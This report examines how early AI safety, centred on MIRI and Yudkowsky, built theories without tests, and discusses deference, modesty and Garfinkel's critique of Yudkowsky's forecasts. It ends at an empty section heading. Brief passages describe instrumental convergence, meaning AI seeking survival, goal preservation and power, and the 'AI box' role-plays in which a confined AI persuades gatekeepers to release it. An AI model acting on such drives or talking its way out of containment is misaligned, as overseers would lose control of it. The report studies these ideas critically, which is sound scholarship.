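# Epistemic hazards of research communities built around untested theories: the case of early AI safety

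## What was early AI safety, and why could its theories not be tested?

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of the field descends from a small community that formed around the year 2000, when no machine came close to the abilities that worried its members. They developed detailed theories of what a superintelligence, a machine far better than any human at almost every intellectual task, would do. In this report, "early" AI safety means the period until about 2016, when the community had almost nothing on which to test those theories. The case is relevant to what tends to go wrong in research communities when theory gets far ahead of evidence, and how their members would find out.

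Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The early community mostly spoke of "Friendly AI", and "alignment" came into use only in the 2010s. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as matching people at most work. An existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002), is roughly a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

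### The people and institutions

The community's first institution was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. "Singularity" was a popular name for the moment when machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged 20, founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013, and MIRI now describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. He changed his mind through reasoning, not because a machine had misbehaved. His essay *The Magnitude of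 His Own Folly* describes unspoken doubts that built up for some time and then surfaced all at once.

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute released a nearly book-length document, *Creating Friendly AI*. *Creating Friendly AI* gave the background to a set of design guidelines and said that some of them might become necessary "in the near future". A month later the institute launched Flare, a programming language meant to help build a superhuman AI, but it cancelled the project in 2003. The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor, and held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012.

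Yudkowsky's influence probably owed more to his writing than to any of this. From 2006 he wrote at length about human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI on Overcoming Bias, a blog started by the economist Robin Hanson. Those posts became the initial content of LessWrong, a community blog he opened in February 2009. The institute described LessWrong at the time as a key venue for recruitment, and many of its visiting fellows had first come across the institute there. Several of its larger donors first encountered it through a Harry Potter fan fiction that Yudkowsky began in 2010. Many of today's most prominent researchers credit his writings, including the fan fiction, with shaping their decision to join the field, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Because the field recruited so heavily through one author's essays, it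 is an obvious place to look for a founder effect, a lasting feature of a field that comes from the interests or opinions of the people who started it.

Bostrom brought the same concerns into academia through the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which he directed from 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the arguments to a much wider public. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls the book the most detailed argument for one particular risk from AI but declines to endorse all of it.

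More people, and eventually most of the money, came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to find the causes where a given effort does the most good. It began with causes such as malaria nets and deworming, and risks from AI later moved near the top of its list. Its members debate these priorities on the Effective Altruism Forum. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell examined the Singularity Institute in 2011 and 2012 and explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it to donors. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving and is the main funder of Transformer, according to a disclosure in the article on insularity.

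The isolation was ending by 2016, when Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, founded a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, to work on AI that stays compatible with human interests.

### Four theories

The ideas are older than the community. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), then the institute's executive director, traced robots that wipe out humanity to Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, and machines that ruin human life by obeying a benevolent rule to a 1947 novelette by Jack Williamson. The community tried to turn such stories into factual claims and join them into one argument. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) derived the institute's strategy from theses about what it called "purely factual questions about AI". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) set out four core theses side by side.

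The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than people at all intellectual tasks could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky added that this might happen too fast for people to react, so that the goals of the first AI to go through it could determine the future.

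In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a highly intelligent machine need not be good. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, even one as pointless as counting the grains of sand on an island. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He claimed only that such minds are possible in principle, which leaves open how easy it would be to build one with a chosen goal.

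Bostrom also argued for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Whatever its goal, an agent is more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps that goal and controls more resources, so many kinds of agent would probably seek these things, along with power. A machine could harm people without malice because, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "you are made of atoms that it can use for something else".

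In the remaining thesis, Yudkowsky held that human values are complex, meaning that even the shortest computer program that specified them would be long. No brief instruction, such as "make humans happy", could therefore specify what people would want such a machine to do. Bostrom had given an early illustration in 2002, in which a superintelligence given a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

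Together, the theses imply that designers must work out how to give an AI human values, and how to keep its goals stable while it rewrites itself, before the first such system exists. MIRI therefore worried less about bad people building AI than about nobody knowing how to build a self-modifying AI with known and stable preferences.

### What stood in for tests

These theories could not be tested for two reasons. First, the systems they described did not exist. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's short overview of its case, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote, "We don't know how to build an AI with human-level intelligence." Second, the event the community feared could happen only once. Bostrom observed in 2002 that societies learn to deal with epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but that an existential catastrophe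 allows no second attempt. The early community therefore had no feedback loop for its central claims, meaning no regular way to learn from real-world results whether its judgements were right, which most sciences depend on.

A comparison Yudkowsky used in 2013 illustrates the gap. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite that could sustain a nuclear reaction. Whether the reaction died away or grew depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction would die away if *k* was below 1 and grow exponentially if it was above 1. Fermi had calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. After adding the 57th layer, his team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time. The neutron level rose and flattened after each step until *k* reached 1.0006, when it kept rising and doubled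 every two minutes. They shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Fermi's theory of neutrons was good enough to predict the threshold, and he could approach it gradually while measuring the neutron level.

Yudkowsky asked the corresponding question about minds. When an AI uses its abilities to improve itself, is the return below 1, slightly above 1, or far above 1? Suppose that an effort of size *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*). Reinvesting that gain yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), and the process stalls almost at once. For *w* = 1,000, using natural logarithms, the successive values are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. If the return is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, a view that Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson, whom he had debated in blog posts in late 2008. A return far above 1 produces an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understood cognitive algorithms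 well enough to calculate the answer as Fermi had done, and he hoped only to settle larger, less exact questions.

The evidence he did have was indirect. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that intelligence does not become exponentially harder to improve. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote. Computer chess seemed to point the other way, since a given program needed exponentially more computing power to make linear gains in playing strength, although chess algorithms had lately improved much faster than chess hardware. These facts are relevant to a machine that rewrites its own code, but applying any of them to one requires a string of assumptions.

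Much of the argument elsewhere relied on thought experiments. Yudkowsky argued for orthogonality by imagining a machine that can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips. Connecting its answers to motors would produce a capable agent that pursues nothing but paperclips. To argue that an AI would keep its goals while modifying itself, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people. Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* used "intuition pumps" from moral philosophy, imagined cases that draw out a judgement, to argue that people cannot easily specify what they want. Such cases can show that something is possible, or that a comfortable assumption does not follow, but they are much weaker guides to how likely engineers are to build the machine described.

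Yudkowsky also tried role-play. In the "AI box" sessions, he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Timelines lists three sessions, two in 2002 and one in 2005, and the gatekeeper gave in each time. The gatekeeper in 2005 was Carl Shulman, later a co-author of the institute's 2010 overview. In a 2008 essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported two more sessions that he had lost, which makes three wins in five. The sessions are some evidence that a determined talker can sometimes persuade a person whose task is to refuse, but there were few of them, and none involved an actual AI.

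From 2013 MIRI put its effort mainly into mathematics. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) worked on general concepts because so little was known about how the eventual systems would be designed. Their topics included decision theory, the study of what it means to choose well; logical uncertainty, or how to hold degrees of belief about mathematical statements that one has neither proved nor refuted; and "Vingean reflection", the problem of how an agent can reason reliably about a successor more intelligent than itself. Mathematical work can get feedback because other people can check whether a proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions. But it remained an open question whether real AI systems would satisfy those assumptions.

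### Why begin before the evidence?

The founders knew they had little evidence. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) noted that there were no actuarial statistics for AI like those for asteroid strikes, and no confirmed model for calculating a probability. He opened the chapter by warning that the greatest danger in AI was people deciding too soon that they understood it.

In the same chapter, published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky took seriously the objection that an attempt on the problem at that stage would fail, or would produce "anti-science instead of science". Part of his answer was that the people who might solve the problem have to begin training years before anyone urgently needs them, because, by a rule of thumb from research on expertise, nobody does outstanding work in a field without at least ten years of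 effort. He added that being unready for a danger does not remove it, and that researchers who could not yet make progress should get to the point where they could as quickly as possible.

Yudkowsky did not want a crash programme. He predicted that if a foundation suddenly offered a hundred million dollars, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals and produce "a mess of false solutions". He preferred multi-year grants for young scientists who had come to the problem of their own accord. He also saw an advantage in the subject being unfashionable, because anyone who spoke about it then was presumably sincere.

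The 2010 overview by Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that AI researchers had underestimated the difficulty of their task ever since the Dartmouth conference of 1956. But it argued that nobody could rule out a sudden advance, and that with stakes so high it seemed best to plan for the possibility that AI would arrive in the medium term. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker for MIRI gave a blunter reason for starting technical work, that no one else would.

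One sympathetic reader, however, commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda* as posted on LessWrong, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The reader thought that safety and capability had to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Starting early gives researchers more time if the hard problems are the same for every design, but if the problems depend on the design, years of theory may not apply to the systems that people eventually build.

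### Five hazards

A community that works this way runs risks even if everyone in it is competent and honest. When experiments cannot settle a dispute, people judge who is right by other signs, such as reputation, agreement or fluency in the subject, and those signs can mislead.

- Members may practise too much deference, which is adopting another's view, or moving towards it, because of who holds it and not because of the reasons given.
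- They may mistake repetition for evidence, as happens in an information cascade, a run of people who each follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so that later agreement adds no information.
- Insularity, a group's habit of exchanging ideas, staff, money and criticism mainly within itself, can shut out the people best placed to notice an error.
- If the community's claims are not falsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against them, a mistake can last indefinitely.
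- A private vocabulary can make a doubtful assumption pass for an agreed term, and it raises the cost of objecting for anyone who has not learned it.

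## When is it reasonable to adopt someone else's view?

Everyone takes most of their views from other people. A person can become an expert on a few questions, such as how tariffs affect an economy or whether a vaccine is safe, but nobody has time to do so for every question that matters to them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepted this in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), even though he has repeatedly warned newcomers to AI safety against deferring. Deference can make people's beliefs more accurate if they can tell who knows better than they do, which is hard in a field without tests.

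### Belief and authority

*Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022), an essay for effective altruists, distinguishes two kinds of deference that people often confuse. Epistemic deference means adopting someone's view because they probably know better, as patients do with doctors. Deference to authority means going along with someone because of a formal or social expectation. For example, a person helping a friend cook may cut the carrots the friend's way while still thinking another way is better.

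Authority is useful for coordination. Programmers on a large project need someone to settle the main design choices, even if few of them would have made the same ones, and each can decide whether to join on those terms. Cotton-Barratt thought that effective altruists were too reluctant to ask for this kind of deference openly. If leaders cannot ask people to follow a plan without believing in it, they may press them to believe in it, which coordinates them less well and does more damage to their thinking. One reader found the essay "tone-deaf, indeed chilling", given how much money and influence the movement's centre had at the time. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was trying to prevent the kind of obedience this reader objected to. Some readers preferred the phrase "delegating choices", which makes it clearer that people can act on a plan without believing in it.

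In a small research institute the two kinds are easy to confuse, because the person who sets the agenda often also knows the most about it. Employees may start by treating the director's view as a working assumption and end up believing it. Junior people also have a motive to present a senior person's view as their own, since senior people tend to see independent agreement as a sign of good judgement.

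Both kinds of deference can go wrong when someone defers to the wrong person, or chooses well but communicates too little with that person. Someone who reads one article and then guesses what its author would do in a new situation may do worse than someone who thinks for themselves, because the author knows nothing about the situation and the reader knows little of the author's reasoning. Deferring also slows learning, since people who act on their own ideas find out sooner where those ideas fail. When people defer to others who are themselves deferring, those at the end of the chain have almost no contact with whoever first reached the view. They cannot tell how many people reached it independently, and they may keep repeating it after its originator has changed their mind. Cotton-Barratt saw no good alternative to such chains in general, but he was more comfortable when a whole group relied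 on one known source, such as an expert report, because everyone could see that they were doing so.

### Keeping two sets of beliefs

People can limit the damage by keeping two answers to the same question. The first, an independent impression, is what a person would believe based only on the arguments and evidence, including those learned from others. The second, an all-things-considered belief, also takes into account what other people believe.

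The community had this idea before LessWrong existed. *Independent impression*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference wiki, traces it to an April 2008 discussion on Overcoming Bias. A reader complained that there was no accepted term for the opinion a person holds before taking other people's into account, and Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression".

Gregory Lewis argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that people should usually report their impressions, which are based on the evidence alone, and keep their all-things-considered beliefs, which also take account of other people's views, for their own decisions. Suppose Adam's impression is that a claim is 80% likely, while Beatrice and Charlie each put it at 40%. The average is about 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved halfway to Adam and reports 60%, the average rises to 60%. Adam's opinion then counts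 one and a half times, and nobody can tell this from the reported numbers.

A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty* described unpublished simulations of the same problem. Members of a crowd take turns guessing a cow's weight, and each guess mixes the crowd's average so far with the guesser's own noisy observation. The more they rely on the average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the cow's true weight. Each guesser may benefit from relying on the average, but adds less new information to it. Unchecked, this can produce an information cascade.

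In practice the two answers are hard to keep apart. Hanson pointed out in 2009 that knowledge can fall anywhere between first-hand and second-hand. It is unclear, for example, whether someone who has just looked something up in an encyclopedia, or someone who vaguely remembers doing so long ago, has an impression or only a belief. The problem was worse in early AI safety, where many people had learned the arguments from the same few essays. Even if they ignored what Yudkowsky believed, they could still be working only with the considerations he had chosen to write about.

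### Can anyone identify the experts?

Cotton-Barratt's case for epistemic deference is that, for most questions, people can identify someone whose judgement would be better than their own if that person had the same facts. If they care most about accuracy, and will make the effort to find out what that person would conclude, they should defer.

People sometimes have priorities other than accuracy, and one commenter on *Deferring* argued that these depend on a person's role. Someone who makes high-stakes decisions should use every source, including other people's opinions. An expert whom others rely on should be slow to adopt colleagues' views, so that the expert's opinion adds something to theirs. An explorer, who looks for ideas that everyone else has missed, may reasonably accept a greater chance of being wrong. The early community needed explorers more than most fields do, because nobody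 knew which approach to alignment would work.

The effort is rarely worthwhile for a minor question, but most of the difficulty lies in identifying the right person to defer to. Cotton-Barratt recommended deferring early on when learning an established subject, such as a branch of chemistry, where people roughly agree on how to measure progress. Early AI safety was not yet established in this sense, and he explicitly left such fields out of his recommendation, saying he was more confused about what to advise there.

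He also thought deferring to others made more sense when people would learn little from doing the work themselves. That is sound advice if others get good feedback, but if nobody does, the supposed experts have had no better chance to learn than anyone else.

Suppose you think a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and then an expert who endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones endorses it. Out of 100 such claims, the expert would endorse 16 of the 20 true ones and 16 of the 80 false ones. Half of the endorsed claims are true, so the endorsement should raise your estimate from 20% to 50%.

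Now you may not know whether the expert has this skill. If the expert is equally likely to be someone who says yes 80% of the time whatever the truth, the chance of hearing yes to a true claim is still 80%, but the chance of hearing yes to a false one is the average of 20% and 80%, which is 50%. Out of 100 claims, 20 of them true, you would expect 16 endorsements of true claims and 40 of false ones, so the chance that an endorsed claim is true is 16/56, or about 29%. The endorsement also makes it less likely that the expert is skilled. A skilled judge would endorse only 32% of such claims, compared with 80% for an indiscriminate one, so the chance that the expert is skilled falls from 50% to about 29%.

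A track record helps only if it distinguishes the two kinds of expert. Both kinds endorse 80% of true claims, so a list of true claims that the expert endorsed does not help. The record has to show how the expert judged claims that turned out to be false.

| What you know about the expert | Your estimate after a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Certainly skilled | 50% |
| Equally likely to be skilled or indiscriminate | 29% |
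| The same, but the expert once rejected a claim that proved false | 38% |
| The same, but the expert did so twice | 46% |
| Certainly indiscriminate | 20% |

These figures apply only if the expert's answer does not rest on the same evidence that led you to 20%. If it does, the answer should change your estimate less. The early community's central claims had not been shown to be true or false, so nobody could know how often an expert had been right about them.

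### Where expertise develops

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposing views of expert judgement. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions under pressure after considering only one option. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after the training school's results showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

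Kahneman and Klein (2009) expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop reliable intuitions only in an environment regular enough to provide valid cues, and after long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

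Long-term political forecasting fails the test. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein thought the task itself was impossible. To illustrate this, they asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They did not discuss AI, but forecasts of what a superintelligence will do, or when someone will build one, are much more like these forecasts than like the work of nurses or fire commanders. Nobody had seen an intelligence explosion, so nobody could have learned the warning signs from repeated cases.

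Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job but not others. Auditors may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. By the same reasoning, someone who writes brilliantly about human bias, or proves difficult theorems, may have no special skill at forecasting technology.

Someone's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. People feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is weak and repetitive, and others then believe them more than they should. The main theses of early AI safety supported one another, so its members may have felt and inspired more confidence than their evidence justified.

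But the finding is about intuitive judgements, which come to mind without explicit reasoning. Readers don't have to trust Bostrom's intuition to assess his argument that great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. The finding applies much more to judgements that nobody could fully explain, such as how soon AI would arrive or which line of research looked promising. Newcomers probably needed help most with these judgements, where they also had the least reason to trust anyone's answer.

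In *Epistemic deference*, Rice lists some ways to choose whom to follow, such as looking at a person's bets and predictions, their performance in other fields, or whom other clever people follow. In early AI safety, most of the relevant predictions hadn't been resolved, success in other fields might not carry over, and the other clever people might have been deferring too. Rice also suggests picking part of someone's argument at random and checking it thoroughly. That was probably the best option available, though it takes some expertise to do well.

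Even a large group of specialists can mislead. The commenter on *Deferring* who distinguished decision-makers, experts and explorers also noted that the people who know most about a hypothesis are often those most selected for believing it. For example, someone who thinks the danger from AI is nonsense is unlikely to spend ten years studying it. The result is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or arguments one sees were filtered by a process related to the conclusion.

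### What deference costs

Benson-Tilsen's *Dangers of deference* (2022) lists eleven ways deference causes harm, though he agrees that it often makes sense. Several are harms to the person who defers. Someone who defers receives a conclusion without the reasoning behind it, so they cannot work out what it implies in a new situation or which new facts should change it. They also have less reason to look for new facts, because they are going to defer anyway. They may find the work discouraging, since they cannot fully see why it is worth doing.

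People may also adopt a view that the other person never held. They often infer a leader's beliefs from the leader's actions, which may be compromises, old habits or public relations. For example, a director might tell donors that a project is more promising than he thinks it is, and a newcomer who hears this might plan a career around it.

Deference also harms the group. Members who defer to the same people make the same mistakes and leave the same possibilities unexplored. If donors also defer, hype, fraud and grabs for power become easier, because nobody checks the claims that attract the money. If people choose whom to follow based on whom others follow, a small early lead in reputation can grow without any new evidence of good judgement.

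Benson-Tilsen advised readers to keep these effects in mind, to distinguish people's stated beliefs from those guessed from their behaviour, and to give substantial weight in decisions to what they can see for themselves. His list has no cases or measurements, so it describes what can go wrong but not how often. One commenter replied that delegating one's beliefs saves a great deal of effort and probably makes them more accurate, provided one chooses mainstream thinkers over contrarians. The leading thinkers in early AI safety were contrarians, so this argument does not support deferring to them.

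Another commenter suggested deferring to others mainly about what to investigate. When someone you trust is confident of a surprising view, you look into whatever they looked into, using your own judgement throughout. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a better question on which to defer. The approach seems well suited to a field without tests, because bad advice wastes some time but does not directly create a false belief.

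### The dispute over modesty

Suppose you have studied a question and reached a view, but equally capable people disagree. Lewis argued that in nearly all cases, you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of one other epistemic peer, meaning someone as likely as you to be right.

He asked readers to imagine two such peers, Adam and Beatrice, looking at a tree. After they share all their reasons, Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, because over ten thousand similar disputes his errors would be smaller than if he favoured either peer. Adam has no more reason than the outsider to think himself the better judge, so he should also say 60%. If Adam adds weight for his own observations, he counts them twice, since they already went into his 80%.

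Averaging the guesses of more peers reduces error further. If the guesses are unbiased and their errors independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the average of a hundred guesses has about a tenth of the error of one. When the others are real experts, Lewis wanted people to defer almost completely, as someone with a sundial should to someone with an atomic clock. He admitted in a footnote that simple averaging is not exactly right, and gave an example. Two coins are flipped, and two people each see a different one land heads. Each reports a 50% chance that both are heads. The average is 50%, but once they hear each other's reports both can be certain, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero.

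In *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017, Yudkowsky attacked what he called "modest epistemology". His target was wider than Lewis's essay, as a reader commented when Lewis posted the essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus. Yudkowsky thought people should spend most of their time on the question itself rather than on who is reliable. His main objection was that modesty requires people to ignore information about themselves. Someone who has studied the research on bias and practised correcting for it must disregard this and reason as just another person who thinks their methods are good, a group that includes every crank. He argued that the same logic would also require everyone to assign a chance of about one in three to being asleep right now, because dreamers usually think they are awake.

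He also asked why modest people do not believe in God, as most of humanity does. Lewis answered by putting the chance that God exists at 10%. He discounted ordinary believers because they had not reached their belief independently, and philosophers of religion because religious people are more likely to enter that field. But he conceded that such adjustments begin to look like ordinary argument about whether God exists. Lewis himself gave another hard case, in which experts on explosives in the early 1940s would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project knew otherwise. To defer to the right experts, one had to see that the question was about physics.

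In early AI safety, it was unclear whether the experts on superintelligence were the people who built AI systems, most of whom had given it little thought, or the few who had thought about it for years but hadn't built any. Someone who wanted to defer to experts still had to use their own judgement to decide which group to trust.

The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear, but Lewis and Yudkowsky still disagree about how often an individual can tell that the experts are wrong. Lewis would ask anyone who dismisses a body of experts as biased, "How are you better?" He thought that even admired contrarians, though right more often than chance, were wrong more often than not. Yudkowsky said he would take modesty very seriously if he saw its advocates outperform other people. Neither offered a systematic count. Readers pointed out to Yudkowsky that in forecasting tournaments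 a careful average beats almost every individual, though some people are consistently better than others. Most tournament questions resolve fairly soon, so the results are limited evidence about theories of superintelligence.

Yudkowsky did defer to particular people. He once disagreed with a colleague, Anna Salamon, about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they cannot get back. She wanted to try an improvised lesson. He insisted on a carefully written script, which took about two months and failed badly. After that, he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. He noted that outsiders would have backed him because his record as a teacher looked more impressive. The story supports his view that visible status can mislead, but it also fits Kahneman and Klein's view, because he learned whom to trust from a trial that could fail within months,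 and he had no such trial for his theories about AI.

Yudkowsky knew that his approach was open to abuse. In *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017), another chapter of the book, he warned careless readers, "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it". Some critics on the Effective Altruism Forum think the movement's members usually err in this direction, by being too iconoclastic. They compare expert opinion to the stock market, which is often wrong but still very hard to beat. To do better, a person has to catch errors that the experts would not correct themselves, without adding more errors of their own. Few people can do this for more than a handful of questions, so these critics recommend having few unorthodox views and submitting them to academic journals. The comparison is weaker for early AI safety, because very few academics were working on the problem and there was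 little established opinion to beat. It applies more clearly where the community took positions on subjects with many experts, such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Lewis shared the complaint about arrogance, but he also saw "fawning obeisance to a small set of people" among effective altruists and LessWrong's readers, who adopted those people's eccentric views. A group of overconfident eccentrics with competing theories might at least produce new ideas. Lewis was giving his impression, and he named nobody. But arrogance and deference can coexist because, as Rice points out, a person can defer completely to one thinker and still ignore everyone else.

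## Did the field defer too much to its founders?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to develop the case that AI could cause human extinction, but the argument about deference is mostly about Yudkowsky, whose essays brought many people into the field. People probably deferred to him too much about how likely a catastrophe was and which research to do first. The evidence comes mainly from people who took part, so it is stronger on whether deference happened than on how common it was.

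### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and that the most people could hope for was to "die with dignity". The essay badly frightened some readers. That June, Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long time. He thought the arguments were well worth reading and the risk was serious, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He noted that Yudkowsky did not ask for deference and had often warned against it.

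His case rested on six examples, which he openly called cherry-picked.

| Date | What Yudkowsky claimed or did | Date or probability he gave | How Garfinkel classed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly and, by default, cause extinction | "No later than 2010" | Fairly clear-cut |
| About 2001 | Expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Fairly clear-cut |
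| 2008 | Expected a small team with little computing power to set off an intelligence explosion | No probability | Somewhat disputable |
| Early 2010s | Treated the arguments for AI risk as close to decisive | About 50% chance of doom, as he later recalled | Somewhat disputable |
| 2016 | Rested the case for AI risk on "coherence arguments" | No probability | Somewhat disputable |
| Up to 2022 | Did not publicly take these mistakes into account | None | "Somewhat meta" |

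In 1999, Yudkowsky worried about nanotechnology that could build things atom by atom, including weapons able to destroy the planet. He wanted a superintelligence first, as protection. In a mailing list reply, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, den Otter (1999) quoted Yudkowsky's estimates that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving, that a nanotechnology war would come before 2015 and perhaps as early as 2003, and that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020. Den Otter answered that Yudkowsky overestimated the danger from nanotechnology and underestimated the danger from superintelligence, which is close to what Yudkowsky came to think within a few years.

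If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. But this forecast also failed on a point that can be checked, since no such technology had appeared by 2010.

Yudkowsky's prediction about his own team is less damning than it looks in the table. The institute's website gave the same dates in October 2000, but called them only a guess that depended heavily on funding. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky set 2010 as a target because he thought it was the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, though not the most likely date, so these dates were partly goals. But the institute was very sure of its methods. In the documentation for Flare, a programming language it soon abandoned, it promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically solve. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky apparently thought his theory of AI would let a very small,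 brilliant team succeed. Garfinkel thought little of this work had proved useful, though he admitted that he had not properly read some of the technical documents he cited.

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and writing an AI that can reprogram itself. Garfinkel thought the reasons given were weak for such an extreme forecast. One was that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel also wrote that Yudkowsky had found it at least plausible that economic output could grow by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> in little more than a week, though he acknowledged in a footnote that the figure was Hanson's. Yudkowsky had replied to Hanson that it didn't sound right except for the very last stage.

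Yudkowsky's public statements about the chance of disaster were also milder at times than the 50% he later recalled. In an online exchange with the novelist Greg Egan, he still gave a high estimate, "easily larger than 10%", but said he would drop AI and work on other neglected risks, such as nanotechnology, if anyone could show the odds were below 1%.

Coherence arguments start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some quantity, called utility. Yudkowsky based a 2016 introduction to AI risk on such arguments. Later critics, including the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, argued that the theorem implies little or nothing about how future AI systems will behave.

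Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Garfinkel that Yudkowsky had disowned his early opinions dozens of times, and that quoting them was like criticising someone's old school essays. Garfinkel had already mentioned Yudkowsky's age and the disavowal. He thought Yudkowsky's accounts of his early mistakes mainly explained why he had been slow to worry about AI, and did not address his overconfidence about technology. Garfinkel also rejected the comparison with school essays, because very few people of about twenty conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. He added that the old belief closely resembled the one Yudkowsky held in 2022.

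After a long discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had shown some negative evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability but had hardly weighed it against the years Yudkowsky had spent on the subject, so his main conclusion was under-supported. He also conceded that he should have explained how he chose his examples. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and come away thinking that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He had meant to argue this but found that he couldn't defend it, and he kept the examples that had first come to mind. He said he would now add caveats to the example about coherence arguments or drop it.

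He still held that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public. He also stood by his claim that deference to Yudkowsky had shaped many people's views. His best evidence was the reaction to Yudkowsky's April 2022 essay, which contained no substantial new arguments. He doubted that the same essay by anyone else would have had nearly as much effect.

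The six examples are enough to make Yudkowsky's confidence in 2022 a poor reason for anyone else to be confident, because he had been nearly as sure of a different catastrophe before and had been wrong. They were selected, so they cannot show how often he was right. Two of them date from his early twenties or before, and people still argue about the others.

### Whose ideas and whose probabilities?

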